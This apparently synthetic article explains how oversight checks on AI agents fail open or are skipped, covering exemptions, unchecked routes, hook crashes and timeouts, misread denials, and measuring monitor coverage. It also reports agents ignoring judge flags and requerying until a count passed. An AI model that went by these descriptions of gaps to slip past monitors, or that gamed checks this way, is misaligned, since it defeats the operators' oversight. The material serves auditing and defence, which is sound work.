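# Fail-Open Paths and Trusted Exemptions in the Oversight of AI Agents

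## What it means for a check to fail open or to exempt something

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the model's decisions by reading files, running commands or sending requests over a network. The software returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step. Some of these choices are mistaken or harmful, so organisations that run agents add checks. A check is any component that can allow, deny or flag an agent's action, such as a list of permission rules, a short program, a second model that reads the first one's output, or a person with an approval button. The oversight pipeline is the whole chain of checks, logs and reviewers that comes between an agent's decision and its effect, or just after the effect.

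A check only helps with the actions it evaluates. It fails open when it gives no valid answer, perhaps because it crashed, and the action goes ahead anyway. It fails closed if the action stops instead. Other actions never reach the check, either because nobody set it up to cover them or because of an exemption, a rule that deliberately excuses some actions, users, tools or environments from the check. Security engineers were already working on versions of these problems in the early 1970s, and much of their work applies to agents, though some of it applies less easily.

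### One tool call, start to finish

A hypothetical coding agent works in a company's code repositories and makes 100,000 tool calls a day. A tool call is a structured request for an action, consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. The model can only produce text, so the calls are carried out by the harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools.

A developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent concludes that it needs a newer version of some library. It issues a call to the command-line tool to download and install the library. The harness first compares the command with its permission rules, a set of patterns marked "allow" or "deny". Installing from the company's own package server matches an "allow" pattern, so the harness next runs a hook, a script or service that it calls at a fixed point, in this case before each tool call. This hook is a forty-line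 policy script that looks the library up on an allowlist (a list of items that are permitted or spared a check) and prints a verdict. Finally, the monitor model, a language model or classifier that checks another model's actions, receives the call and the recent transcript and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The harness runs the command if the score is below 70, and otherwise holds the call until a human reviewer approves or refuses it.

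All three automated checks here are blocking checks, meaning each must return a result before the action takes effect. A monitor that read the day's log overnight would also be a check, but not a blocking one, because the library would already be on the machine.

The checks in the story worked because the harness called the hook, the script finished, the monitor model returned a number rather than an empty reply, and no rule made the harness skip any of these steps. Any of these conditions can fail, and with so many calls, even a small failure rate matters. If one of the checks gives no usable answer for one call in a thousand, the harness has to act without it about a hundred times a day, and products differ in what they do by default.

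A wrong answer is a different problem. If the monitor model gives a score of 12 to a command that deserved a 90, a better monitor would fix the error, but it wouldn't help with a call that the monitor never receives.

### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives eight design principles for systems that protect stored data. Most of the ideas in this section come from two of them, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation.

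"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines fail-safe defaults as the principle "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Access is denied by default, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which it is granted. The paper argues that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists what is forbidden tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. In the coding agent, for example, a typing error in an "allow" pattern blocks someone's build and is reported within hours, but one in a "deny" pattern can go unnoticed for a year.

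Fail-safe defaults differ slightly from failing closed, because they concern the case where no rule grants access, while failing closed concerns the case where the check gives no answer. The policy script above follows the fail-safe principle by denying every library missing from its list, yet the harness may still run the command if the script crashes before it prints anything. A reviewer can discover this by breaking the script on purpose and watching the harness, a practice called fault injection, but not by reading the script. Saltzer and Schroeder do extend the principle to a mechanism's "underlying implementation", but the failures they discuss under it are mistakes in design and coding, not checks that stop working during operation.

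Complete mediation is the principle that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. For an agent, this includes the seconds after a restart, when the hooks may not have loaded yet. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is harder once an agent can start helper agents. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed since.

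That last warning applies to current designs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence for coding agents that intercepts each system call, the request a program makes to the core of the operating system, before it takes effect. For decisions that need judgement, a language model assesses whether the request is necessary and safe, given the task and the tool call behind it. AgentBouncer then stores the verdict and reuses it for repeated requests until the end of the agent's run. Storing verdicts is probably unavoidable, since a single command can make thousands of system calls, and limiting their use to one run keeps old verdicts from accumulating. But unless the store also records the context, a request that was harmless under one tool call can pass under a later one where it is harmful.

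*Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) raises a broader objection, calling complete mediation a "sensible but obsolete" view. In a modern network no single device makes the whole decision. A packet filter passes an email it cannot read, other servers scan it for viruses and spam, and the recipient may check a signature at the end. Smith is right about how such systems are arranged, and the coding agent's pipeline is similar: the rules match patterns, the script has information about libraries, and the monitor model has the transcript. But the 1975 wording requires a check on every access and does not require a single component to perform it. When checks are spread across components, an auditor can no longer inspect one gate and has to show that every kind of action meets at least one check able to judge it.

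### The reference monitor

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), published three years before that paper, a panel advising the US Air Force described the component that would do the checking. The panel was concerned about a user with legitimate access to a shared machine who could write and run arbitrary programs on it, a description that fits a coding agent fairly well. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do. The reference monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that someone can analyze and test it and assure that the analysis and tests are complete.

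The coding agent's checks meet these requirements unevenly. The forty-line script is small enough, but it is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit the repository that contains it. The monitor model may run safely on another server, but nobody knows how to analyse a large language model thoroughly enough to assure its answers in all cases. AgentBouncer intercepts actions where a reference monitor would, then passes its harder decisions to a component that cannot meet the size requirement. This may well be sensible, since no short list of rules can determine whether a command serves the developer's purpose. But while the design guarantees that a check happens, it gives much less assurance that the verdict is good.

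Anderson's comment on the second requirement is the most relevant to exemptions. If the system suspends checking for a group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

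A modern name for such a program is a trusted component, meaning a part of the system whose output or behaviour other parts accept without a check. "Trusted" describes how the system treats the component, whether or not the component deserves trust. If the coding agent's operators exempt their test runner from the monitor model on the grounds that it is slow to check and always harmless, on Anderson's view the test runner becomes part of the security apparatus, and so does every test file it executes.

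It is also hard to establish that a check is "always invoked." *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents SoundGate, a gate that admits or refuses an agent's effects on the outside world. The paper verifies the gate's core unusually thoroughly, with a machine search of 804,357 states of concurrent operation and proofs for the unbounded case. The claim that the gate closes the gap still depends on every effect reaching the gate first, which, by the paper's own account, is ensured by careful placement and not proved. A scanning tool looks for code that calls an effect directly, but it misses calls that a program assembles while running and calls inside third-party software.

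### Why "fail-safe" settles nothing

If an electric lock loses power, it should open on a fire exit, because people may be trapped inside, but stay shut on a bank vault. Engineers can call both designs fail-safe, since each guards against the harm its designer feared most. Smith illustrates fail-safe defaults with an emergency exit that combines both ideas, keeping outsiders from coming in while letting insiders out in an emergency. Smith also distinguishes "deny by default", which is about access control, from the looser original phrase, "fail-safe defaults", which also covers safety and control problems.

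When the monitor fails, blocking is the safer choice for most of what the coding agent does. A blocked library install, for example, delays a developer by a few minutes. But suppose the monitor model goes down while the agent is halfway through moving a customer database, with some records in the old place and some in the new. Stopping there would also cause problems, and "fail-safe" does not specify whether the agent should stop or continue. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are better terms because they describe only whether the action went ahead, and whether it should have can be argued separately.

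A system can instead enter a safe state, the reduced set of actions it may still take when a check is unavailable. The coding agent might still be able to read files but not install anything or use the network until the monitor model is available again.

### How current standards define it

MITRE's *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", is an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. It covers products designed to fall back, after an error, to a state "less secure than other options that are available". Under this definition, a system has the weakness if it had a safer fallback and used a worse one, but a broken system doesn't have to stop. The entry's example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the intended connection. When its address table overflows, the switch may start broadcasting everything to everyone, including eavesdroppers.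 Traffic still arrives, so users have little reason to suspect anything. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and so reduce administration and support costs, and warns that at the very least it gives administrators a false sense of security.

Public vulnerability records do not show how common the weakness is. According to the entry, design flaws of this kind are hard to fix and people rarely report them, so most public cases are coding errors instead. This describes the situation in January 2008, but the same reason still applies.

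MITRE also files CWE-636 under Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, the tenth category in the OWASP Top 10:2025, a ranking of web application risks by the security organisation OWASP. The category was new in 2025, according to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), and concerns applications that do not prevent an unusual situation, do not notice it, or respond to it badly. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* lists failing open in this category alongside unhandled errors and error messages that reveal sensitive information, and recommends designing systems that fail closed.

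The US standards agency NIST is less directive. Control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lets the organisation specify the components, the types of failure, the known state each should fail to, and the information to preserve during the failure. NIST's discussion addresses loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability separately from injury to people or destruction of property, so it covers both the vault and the fire exit. For the coding agent, an organisation might specify that if the monitor model returns no score within ten seconds, the agent is limited to reading files, and the pending call and its transcript are kept. The organisation could also specify "continue as normal", which would be a known state too, though under CWE-636 it would be a weakness if a safer fallback existed.

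### Three ways an action goes unchecked

An action can go unchecked because its path has no check, because the check failed and the system continued anyway, or because a rule exempts it.

The library install is an example of a missing check. Many packages run their own setup code during installation, and that code can open files and make network connections. The three checks evaluated the command but not what the setup code then did. According to *Kairos* (2026), monitors placed where the harness hands out tool calls "see only the actions an agent declares". Kairos instead puts its monitor at the only exit from an isolated environment.

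Even builders who try to check every path can miscount the paths. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, claimed to check all 123 paths from agent to system. A rebuilt test later listed every synchronous path that an agent could reach and found 59, of which 43 had a check. *Governed MCP* withdrew the original claim and disclosed six open paths among the system calls.

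A check fails open when an action is sent to it, no usable answer comes back, and the harness lets the action proceed anyway. The policy script may have crashed, the monitor model may have timed out, or the reply may have been garbled. With an exemption, everything works as written, and the action skips the check because somebody decided that actions of its kind, such as read-only commands, need not go to the monitor model. A single action can involve more than one of these gaps. For example, an exempt test runner may start other programs, which then run on a route with no check at all. A setting that reads "proceed if the hook times out" is a deliberate rule, but it belongs with the failed checks because it only matters once something has broken.

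The usual summary figure is coverage, the share of executed or attempted actions, excluding those blocked by other means, that a check evaluated. Here is one invented day for the monitor model:

| Tool calls | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 100,000 |
| Denied earlier by the rules or the script | 2,000 |
| Made through a new tool that bypasses the monitor model | 400 |
| Sent to the monitor model, which timed out | 100 |
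| Exempt as read-only | 24,500 |
| Evaluated by the monitor model | 73,000 |

Coverage is 73,000 out of 98,000, or about 74.5 per cent. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the exemption, which somebody chose and can look up in a configuration file. The timeouts probably left errors in a log. The 400 calls appear in the table only because the harness counts every tool call, whether or not it reaches a check. The setup code's network connections were not tool calls, so both totals leave them out. The true coverage of the agent's actions is therefore lower than the table suggests, by an amount that can't be calculated from the table.

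## Finding the actions that no check sees

An inventory of unchecked actions is more likely to find routes that the harness doesn't know about if it starts from the actions' effects and works backwards to the model. For example, the setup code that runs during a library install appears on no tool list. Checking which tools on the agent's list are covered is easier, because the list is short and already maintained, but it misses these routes.

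### Taking the inventory

The auditor first lists every kind of effect the agent can have outside the model. For the coding agent, these include changing a source file, installing software, running a program, sending data over the network, altering a customer record, starting a helper agent and spending money on cloud machines. People working from memory tend to list what they built the agent to do, so the auditor works from its permissions instead. These include the user account its programs run under, the passwords and access keys they hold, and the network addresses they can reach. If the build machine holds a key to the customer database because a release script once needed it, "alters customer records" belongs on the list, even if nobody meant the agent to touch those records.

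Next, the auditor traces each effect back to the model's decision by asking which program makes the change, what started that program, and so on, until the trail reaches text that the model produced. Most effects have several routes, and each route needs its own row. A source file can change because the agent used its edit tool, ran a shell command, or ran the tests, one of which writes files. Some routes span days, such as when the agent writes a script on Monday and a colleague runs it on Thursday.

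After listing the routes, the auditor marks every check on each one and notes what information the check receives. For example, a permission rule that matches the command "run the tests" evaluates the command but receives no information about the files the tests then write. The auditor also notes whether the check blocks the action or reviews it later, and what evidence there is that the check runs. A logged decision about a real action on that route is stronger evidence than a line in a configuration file, because the log shows that the check ran at least once, while the configuration shows only that somebody intended it to run.

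The last step is to record each gap and assign it to a named person who can change the route or take responsibility for leaving it open. The auditor is usually the wrong choice because they have no authority to change a database tool. The owner can add a check, close the route, or accept the gap until a stated date.

An extract from the coding agent's inventory might look like this, with job titles in place of names:

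| Effect | Route from the model's decision | Checks on the route | Gap | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New library on the build machine | Install command, sent as a tool call | Permission rules, policy script, monitor model | None found | – |
| Data leaves over the network | Setup code in the library, started by the install command | None, though a network filter blocks all unlisted addresses | No check on connections to listed addresses | Head of build systems |
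| Source file changes | Edit tool | Permission rules, monitor model | None found | – |
| Source file changes | A test that writes files, started by the test runner | Permission rules, on the starting command only | Test runner is exempt from the monitor model, and no check covers what the tests write | Head of testing |
| Source file changes | Helper agent | Unknown | Nobody has confirmed that the helper's harness calls the hook or the monitor model | Harness maintainer |
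| Customer record changes | New database tool | Permission rules | Harness does not send these calls to the monitor model | Database tool maintainer |

"Source file changes" has three rows, and an auditor who checked only the edit tool would have recorded the effect as fully checked. The helper agent's row is marked "Unknown", which is acceptable as long as everyone treats it as a gap until someone produces a logged decision. The test runner's exemption is deliberate, but it belongs in the table whether or not it should stand, because the file still changes without a check.

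The network filter in the second row blocks every connection to an unlisted address without evaluating what the agent was trying to do, so it closes part of the route instead of checking it. Connections to listed addresses remain open. Package servers and code hosts often accept uploads as well as downloads, so an agent may still be able to send data out even when the list is short.

Routes are easy to miscount, and the first version of *Governed MCP* miscounted them. Where possible, the auditor should generate the rows from code or from records of what the machine did, then have people explain them.

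### Why placement fixes coverage

A check can only evaluate actions that pass through it. For example, if an agent's calls through a new database tool bypass the monitor, a better monitor model won't catch them. Someone has to route those calls through the monitor.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked out how far this goes for the positions that real products occupy. They listed 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. These include programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, calls to local and remote tool servers, and work that the agent delegates to another agent. They then described eight designs for placing a control. One is a baseline with no control. Three use a gateway, a server that relays requests between the harness and its tools, and differ in how much other traffic the deployment blocks or sends through it. Three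 put the control inside the harness, one of them with a gateway added. The last puts it in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must call to open a file or a connection.

For each path and design, Toyoda and colleagues then worked out whether the control would evaluate the action. A plain gateway checks one of the 15 paths, a harness's own permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel could check 13 without further conditions. Five paths are not checked by any control placed above the kernel, so an organisation could buy a gateway, switch on the harness's permission rules and add a policy engine, and still have no check on those five.

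Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls adds information but not coverage. This must be right for those five paths, since none of the combined controls lies on them. It seems a little too strong for the rest, because their table marks some gateway outcomes as dependent on the wiring. In a few of those cases the harness's own controls miss the path altogether, so adding a well-wired gateway could cover a path or two that they don't.

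The kernel has little information about what an action means, so some checks work poorly there despite these numbers. A harness can give a check the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far. A kernel event typically gives a program, an operation, and a file path or network address, mixed in with events from programs unrelated to the agent. A record that some program opened a customer file gives a monitor model little basis for judging whether reading the file serves the developer's request. This is probably part of the reason that Toyoda and colleagues, when they classified existing products, found that gateways formed the largest group and could assign only one control to the kernel.

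### Comparing the control's log with the kernel's record

The figures above come from reasoning about designs, but guardscope is a framework for testing them. Its first stage analyzes the control's source code to predict which of the 15 paths the control can check, and cites evidence from particular files for each prediction. The second stage runs a real harness with the control in place and labels every action "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect with no evaluation, or "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, stopped it.

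A control cannot log an action that never reached it, so guardscope uses a separate sensor to record what the kernel did during the run, then sorts the actions by comparing that record with the control's log. If the kernel carried out an action and the log holds no decision on it, guardscope counts the action as bypassed. It counts a logged denial only if the kernel's record has no trace of the action, so a control gets no credit for logging "denied" when the action went ahead. The framework can run without the sensor, but then it labels all its results self-reported and unverified. Most coverage figures that a vendor or an internal team produces from its own logs would deserve the same label.

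Before each measurement, guardscope sends one action that the policy must deny and waits until the control has refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that had started but was not yet enforcing the policy would make the design look worse than it is. In a live system, though, actions taken before enforcement began would go unchecked.

Each run replays the same 15 actions (the match with the number of paths is a coincidence) without a language model, so differences between runs come from the control and its position. In the design that combines a gateway with the harness's permission system, the controls evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without evaluation. ActPlane, the kernel control, evaluated seven actions and denied one of them, but missed all seven tool calls and one other action.

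That second result is a reason for caution about the 13-path figure. A control in the kernel can reach 13 paths, but it evaluates only the events its developers chose to intercept, and ActPlane's developers left out the tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the eighth miss to a documented gap in ActPlane, not to its position in the kernel. Still, the two controls missed only one action in common. Each covered seven different actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15. Nobody reported running them together, but Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing a control in the harness with one in the kernel.

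The paper's 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, and only one of the five that escape every placement above the kernel. The claim about the other four rests on a good argument from architecture rather than a measurement, though an auditor can test it on a particular system. The list of paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models that proposed and criticised candidates, and this process can miss paths. However, the plain gateway design gave identical counts on two independently written harnesses, which supports the idea that a check's position matters more than the particular harness.

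"Checked" also means only that the control evaluated the action. The control may have judged the action wrongly, or the policy may not be sensible, so a permission rule that allows everything would still score perfectly.

An auditor can make the same comparison without the framework. For the coding agent, the auditor can take an hour of kernel events from the build machine and the harness's decisions from the same hour, then look for events with no corresponding decision. Matching the two is difficult because the kernel doesn't record which tool call led to an event. guardscope gives actions known targets, so that an event on a particular file or address identifies the action. An auditor can do the same with marked test files.

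The kernel's record also covers only its own machine. If the agent alters customer data on another server, the record on the build machine shows the connection to that server but not the change. For such effects, the auditor should match the database's own change log against the decisions instead.

### Working out the coverage figure

Suppose that on another invented day the coding agent attempts 100,000 tool calls. At least one automated check evaluates 96,000 of them, a network filter stops 1,500 before any check receives them, and 2,500 take effect with no check at all. The 1,500 had no effect and needed no verdict, so they drop out:

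coverage = checked ÷ (checked + bypassed) = 96,000 ÷ 98,500 = 97.5 per cent

On the invented day described earlier, the monitor model alone had coverage of about 74.5 per cent. The new figure includes every call that any check evaluated, even if that check was only a permission rule that matched the first two words of a command. Both figures can be correct for the same agent, so a coverage figure needs to be reported with the name of the check.

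The choice of denominator matters just as much. Excluding prevented calls altogether keeps coverage at 97.5 per cent, even if the agent gets stuck and retries a blocked connection 30,000 times. The other two methods give a different figure after the retries, although the checks have not changed. Counting prevented calls as covered, on the grounds that something stopped them, raises coverage from 97.5 per cent (97,500 out of 100,000) to 98.1 per cent (127,500 out of 130,000). Leaving them in the denominator but out of the numerator lowers coverage to 73.8 per cent.

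Exempt calls raise a similar question, and the temptation to leave them out of the total is stronger. If the monitor model's operators drop the 24,500 read-only calls from the earlier day's total, its coverage rises from 74.5 to 99.3 per cent. The higher figure measures how reliably the monitor model evaluates the calls that its operators want it to evaluate, not the share of the agent's actions that it evaluated. Anyone who publishes the higher figure should say which calls they left out.

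The choice of what to count may matter most. Suppose the kernel's record for the new day contains 40,000 further file writes and network connections, made by programs that the tool calls started, and no check evaluated any of them. Adding these to the denominator gives 96,000 out of 138,500, or 69.3 per cent. This figure is crude because a single command can cause thousands of events, so a noisy program would dominate the result. Separate figures for tool calls and kernel events would be better.

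Total coverage can also be high when coverage of rare actions is low. If 200 of the day's calls release code to the live service, and 150 of those are among the 2,500 that no check evaluated, coverage for releases is only 25 per cent, while total coverage is still 97.5 per cent. The inventory's list of effects is a natural way to split the figure, and for most decisions the coverage of the most damaging effects will be more useful than the total.

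AI companies are becoming interested in publishing numbers of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, including one of how well a company oversees its agents' actions, and gives a snapshot of each from inside Anthropic. Companies' figures will be hard to compare unless each company states what it counted and what it left out.

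*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), from the outside evaluation organisation METR, reports gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents as of 21 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

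### Gaps by route and by type of content

A component can relay traffic without checking it. AISIX, a gateway from API7, passes requests and responses between applications and AI models. It can run content checks on both, which its documentation calls guardrails, for example to look for personal data or forbidden keywords. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, these checks do not apply to the routes for uploading, listing, downloading and deleting files, whatever the operator's settings. Text that a keyword check would block in a chat message therefore passes through unchanged inside a file.

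The gateway's telemetry doesn't show this. The usage record for a file request has fields for evidence from the content checks, but on these routes the fields stay empty and nothing marks that the check didn't run. An operator who attaches a strict check to the whole environment gets no warning that it doesn't cover the file routes. API7 discloses all this and advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway. A better record would distinguish "evaluated, nothing found" from "not evaluated", and an auditor who finds an empty field in any product should find out which of the two it means.

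This also makes it hard to judge coverage from a system diagram. Toyoda and colleagues include AISIX among the gateways they classified from documentation. On a diagram, a file upload passes through the gateway and so appears to be checked. A decision log, or documentation as explicit as API7's, is needed to show that it isn't.

A new software version can reduce a check's coverage even if no one changes the configuration. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. AISIX used to scan this reasoning on three kinds of route, as a side effect of how it read responses, but no longer does. API7 points out that if a blocking rule's forbidden term appears only in the reasoning, the response used to be blocked and now gets through. It is debatable whether a check should read a model's reasoning, but an operator who relied on this scanning would have had to read the documentation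 to learn that it had stopped. A version change is therefore a reason to retest the affected rows of the inventory.

Other gaps come from how operators attach checks to traffic. In AISIX, an operator can put several models in a group and let the gateway choose among them. A check attached to one of those models runs when a request names that model, but not when the gateway picks the model from the group. A check attached to a model never inspects calls to tool servers, and one attached to a tool server never inspects requests to models. AISIX also accepts a check that is attached to nothing, but never runs it. The dashboard marks such a check "Not attached" and the gateway logs one warning, but the check still appears in the configuration file, so an auditor's count of the checks there can include some that never run.

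Content filters can also cover some media and not others. Microsoft's cloud service runs prompts and responses through a set of classifiers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft's documentation from when the service was called Azure AI Foundry stated that this filter did not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If an agent passes the transcript to a language model behind the filter, the filter can check it there. If the agent instead saves the transcript to a file or emails it to a customer, the filter does not check it. The same documentation lists eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested the text filters and warns that quality may vary in others. How well the filter judges text should be recorded separately from whether it runs.

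The same model may also come with different safeguards depending on how people access it. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published by the US broadcaster NPR in November, drew on a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good of AI answers about elections. The study covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). On questions about how to vote, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, the worst rate that NPR reported.

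According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API responses against those on the website and found them comparable.

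Neither statement shows whether the safeguards ran. Comparable answers could mean that the same safeguards were active on both routes, or that the website had extra ones that made little difference to questions about registration deadlines. The nonprofit could see only the answers, and telling these cases apart would require Anthropic's records of which safeguards ran on which requests.

Safeguards can differ depending on how a model is accessed. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* recounts an earlier exchange in which Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and the API later if all went well. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic recently improved how Claude handles requests for voting advice by changing the default instructions on its website. A developer's own software doesn't automatically inherit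 instructions that a company adds to its website. Since a harness usually reaches its model through an API, an auditor who knows of a safeguard only from the chatbot should enter it in the agent's inventory as "Unknown".

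## What happens when a check crashes, times out or gives no usable answer

An inventory shows which checks are on each route, but a check on the right route can still fail to give the harness a usable answer. The harness's code or settings then determine what it does, and the people running it may never have chosen that behaviour.

### Checks that never start, or start and crash

If a developer moves the policy script to another folder and forgets to update the harness's settings, the harness tries to run a file that is no longer there. A fail-open harness logs the error and installs the library anyway. A fail-closed harness refuses every install until someone corrects the path, probably the same morning, because developers will complain.

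When a hook fails because a file is missing, Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, fails open unless the operator has changed a setting. The tool call goes ahead, and the session's transcript shows a "hook error" notice with the message "No such file or directory". Anthropic advises people to watch for this notice the first time a policy hook runs. Someone at the keyboard can do that, but nobody is reading the transcript when an agent runs overnight.

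A check can also fail to start without causing an error. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, reads permission rules from policy files in several directories. According to Google's *Policy engine*, files in the project-level directory currently have no effect. Gemini CLI also ignores an administrator's system-wide policies if the directory that holds them fails a security check. Google has a good reason to do this, because it stops ordinary users from gaining an administrator's powers, but a company that sets the wrong permissions on that directory loses the rules that were supposed to override everyone else's.

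Claude Code has a similar problem. A hook meant to run for every tool on a server named "memory" needs the pattern `mcp__memory__.*`. The shorter pattern `mcp__memory` is valid but matches no tool, so the hook never runs.

A script that starts can still crash, for example because someone left a comma out of the library list. When a program ends, it passes an exit code to whatever started it. By Unix convention, 0 means success and any other number, most often 1, means failure. But Claude Code reserves exit code 2 for "block", so by default a script that crashes with code 1 lets the call through. A script that runs without crashing also lets the call through if its author wrote "exit 1" to mean "refuse", unless it also prints a valid decision.

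*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a fail-closed design for robots that take instructions from a language model. Its gate rejects an action and returns a reason code if the policy checker crashes, the signature is invalid or the mission has expired. If the gate itself crashes, a badly built controller might run the model's raw action, so *AuthGuard-R* recommends requiring every action to pass through the gate before it reaches the robot's motors. A few emergency actions, such as stopping or returning to a safe position, can be approved in advance under a separate policy.

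### Checks that answer late or not at all

When a hook script used as a check hangs, Claude Code cancels it at its time limit, which is 600 seconds by default for most events. It then discards any output and passes the tool call on to the ordinary permission rules. A stalled hook can therefore delay an action by ten minutes and still let it go ahead without the hook's check. Anthropic's advice is "don't count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

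*PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses a language model to keep confidential data out of coding agents' prompts, blocks a prompt if the model doesn't reply within ten seconds, the model's service returns an error, or the reply doesn't parse or contains an unknown verdict. It does so because nobody can undo a leak, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. A shorter time limit lets more unchecked actions through in a fail-open system and blocks more actions in a fail-closed one.

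Timeouts may affect only scattered calls, but an unreachable check affects every call until it comes back. The coding agent makes about 4,200 calls an hour. If the monitor model's server is down for an hour, a fail-open harness runs all of those calls that pass the permission rules and the policy script. The operator gets at best a warning for each call, and the developers notice nothing. A fail-closed harness stops the agent for the hour, so both the operator and the developers notice the outage.

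Overload can have the same result even when every component is working. Suppose the monitor model flags 260 calls a day to be held for a human reviewer who can decide on only 200. If the harness releases any call that has waited 24 hours, it fails open for dozens of calls a day. If it keeps holding them, it fails closed, and the backlog grows by 60 calls a day until someone adds a reviewer or raises the score at which the harness holds a call. A full queue is easier to miss when review happens after the action, because dropping an item delays nobody and the operator finds out only if the system counts dropped items.

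In Claude Code, at most 12 hooks that consult a model can run at the same time. A waiting hook's clock starts only when the hook does, so time spent waiting doesn't count toward its timeout. A different limit drops checks altogether. Skills, which are packages of instructions for the agent, can carry their own hooks, and since version 2.1.304 the skills from one source can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session. A skill that takes the total past the limit still runs, but without any of its hooks, and the operator has to look in the hooks menu or the debug log to find out.

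### Replies that the harness misreads or ignores

A monitor model may return an empty reply, a refusal or an explanation instead of a score. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) describes code that handles such replies badly in STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an article about it. STORM first asks a model whether the topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No.", but the code tests only whether the reply begins with "No". A refusal or a lowercase "no" therefore approves the topic, and the operator sees an ordinary approval. A fail-closed version would approve the topic only if the reply was exactly "Yes."

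But if the request to the model causes an error, the same code in STORM rejects the topic. A single check can fail open or closed depending on what goes wrong, so an auditor has to ask about each kind of failure separately.

An action can even go ahead after a clear denial. In tests of Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, Weng and colleagues found that the policy engine denied a click in every run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the decision. A log of the policy engine's verdicts would have shown nothing wrong. The guardscope rule addresses this by counting a logged denial only if the kernel has no record of the action. A fail-closed harness runs a call only after receiving an explicit "allow" for that call, so the action doesn't run if the verdict doesn't reach it.

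A denial can also arrive too late to take effect. Claude Code stops reading a hook's output shortly after the hook's own process exits, so if the hook has left the decision to a background process that hasn't answered by then, a denial doesn't block the call.

In other designs the agent receives the denial but can ignore it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models on tasks in which a data source sometimes returned a wrong count without any error. A judge model that could see the results of extra queries flagged 82.4 per cent of the faulty runs. When the flag was only advice, the agent reported the flagged count anyway in 77.4 per cent of flagged runs, and 71.2 per cent of faulty runs ended in a wrong answer. When the harness accepted only counts that had passed a check, the share of wrong answers fell to between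 0.5 and 24.8 per cent, depending on the model. The remaining errors arose because agents kept querying until another count passed. The errors were wrong numbers rather than harmful actions, so the percentages may not carry over to security checks. Still, a warning that the agent can ignore is a weak substitute for one that the harness enforces.

### How common the problem is

Reading a program's code shows which checks it has, but not which ones are missing. To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues worked out what the code ought to check separately from what it does check. They studied 40 popular open-source agent systems, totalling 13.4 million lines of code, and found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The request might be to choose the next tool, summarise a conversation or judge whether an action is safe.

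For each job that a call site does, AI agents drew up two lists of constraints, which the study calls contracts. The constraints cover when the program may call the model, what the request must contain and which replies the program may accept. One agent read the code and described the purpose of the call, but not how the code achieved it. A second agent derived the expected contract from that description alone, and could include a constraint only if it could identify a concrete failure that would occur without it. A third agent extracted the implemented contract from the code alone, and a fourth compared the two contracts. The separation matters because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook what the code omits. Three of the human authors reviewed the agents' work, some of it by sampling, and made 17,428 judgements with very high agreement.

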